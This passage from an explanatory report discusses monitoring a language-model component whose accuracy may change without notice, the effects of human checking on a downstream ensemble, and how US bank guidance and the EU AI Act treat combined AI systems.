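They also recommend giving recent results more weight when a model may change without warning. Suppose the new extractor's flags are right 98% of the time for a year, and then an unannounced update lowers the figure to 50%. Four weeks later, the average over all the checks would still be about 95%. If each week's checks counted 20% less than the following week's, the estimate would be about 70%. But the weighted estimate depends on fewer checks, so it varies more by chance.

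The evidence for this approach is still limited and comes mostly from robotics and from programs that search for good designs or experiments. In one comparison that Samani and Atkeson review, a program tested a language model's suggestions against measured results before deciding whether to use them. When the suggestions helped, it did as well as a program that always used them, and it did better when the suggestions did harm.

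In a mixed system, changing how much people check one component can also disrupt the next one. An ensemble trained on uncorrected flags would give wrong scores if nurses began correcting the flags before the ensemble used them, as would an ensemble trained on corrected flags if nurses stopped correcting them. The simplest solution is to check flags after the ensemble produces its score, just before a visit. Otherwise, the hospital should treat each change in the amount of checking as a system update and rerun its tests.

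### What regulators ask for

Current US guidance for banks treats the two halves of a mixed system separately. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance. It describes assessing model risk "both individually and in aggregate" as sound practice, and the aggregate includes interactions among models. Because it excludes generative AI, however, it would cover a bank's tree ensemble but not the language model that supplies its inputs. One of the other two regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI in November. That framework suggests judging risk more by the consequences of each use than by the model's technical sophistication, which is closer to looking at the whole system. But the April guidance is not enforceable,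 and the November framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). So neither document obliges a bank to test the assembled system. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because Article 15 applies its accuracy and robustness requirements to high-risk AI systems, while other articles set separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet.
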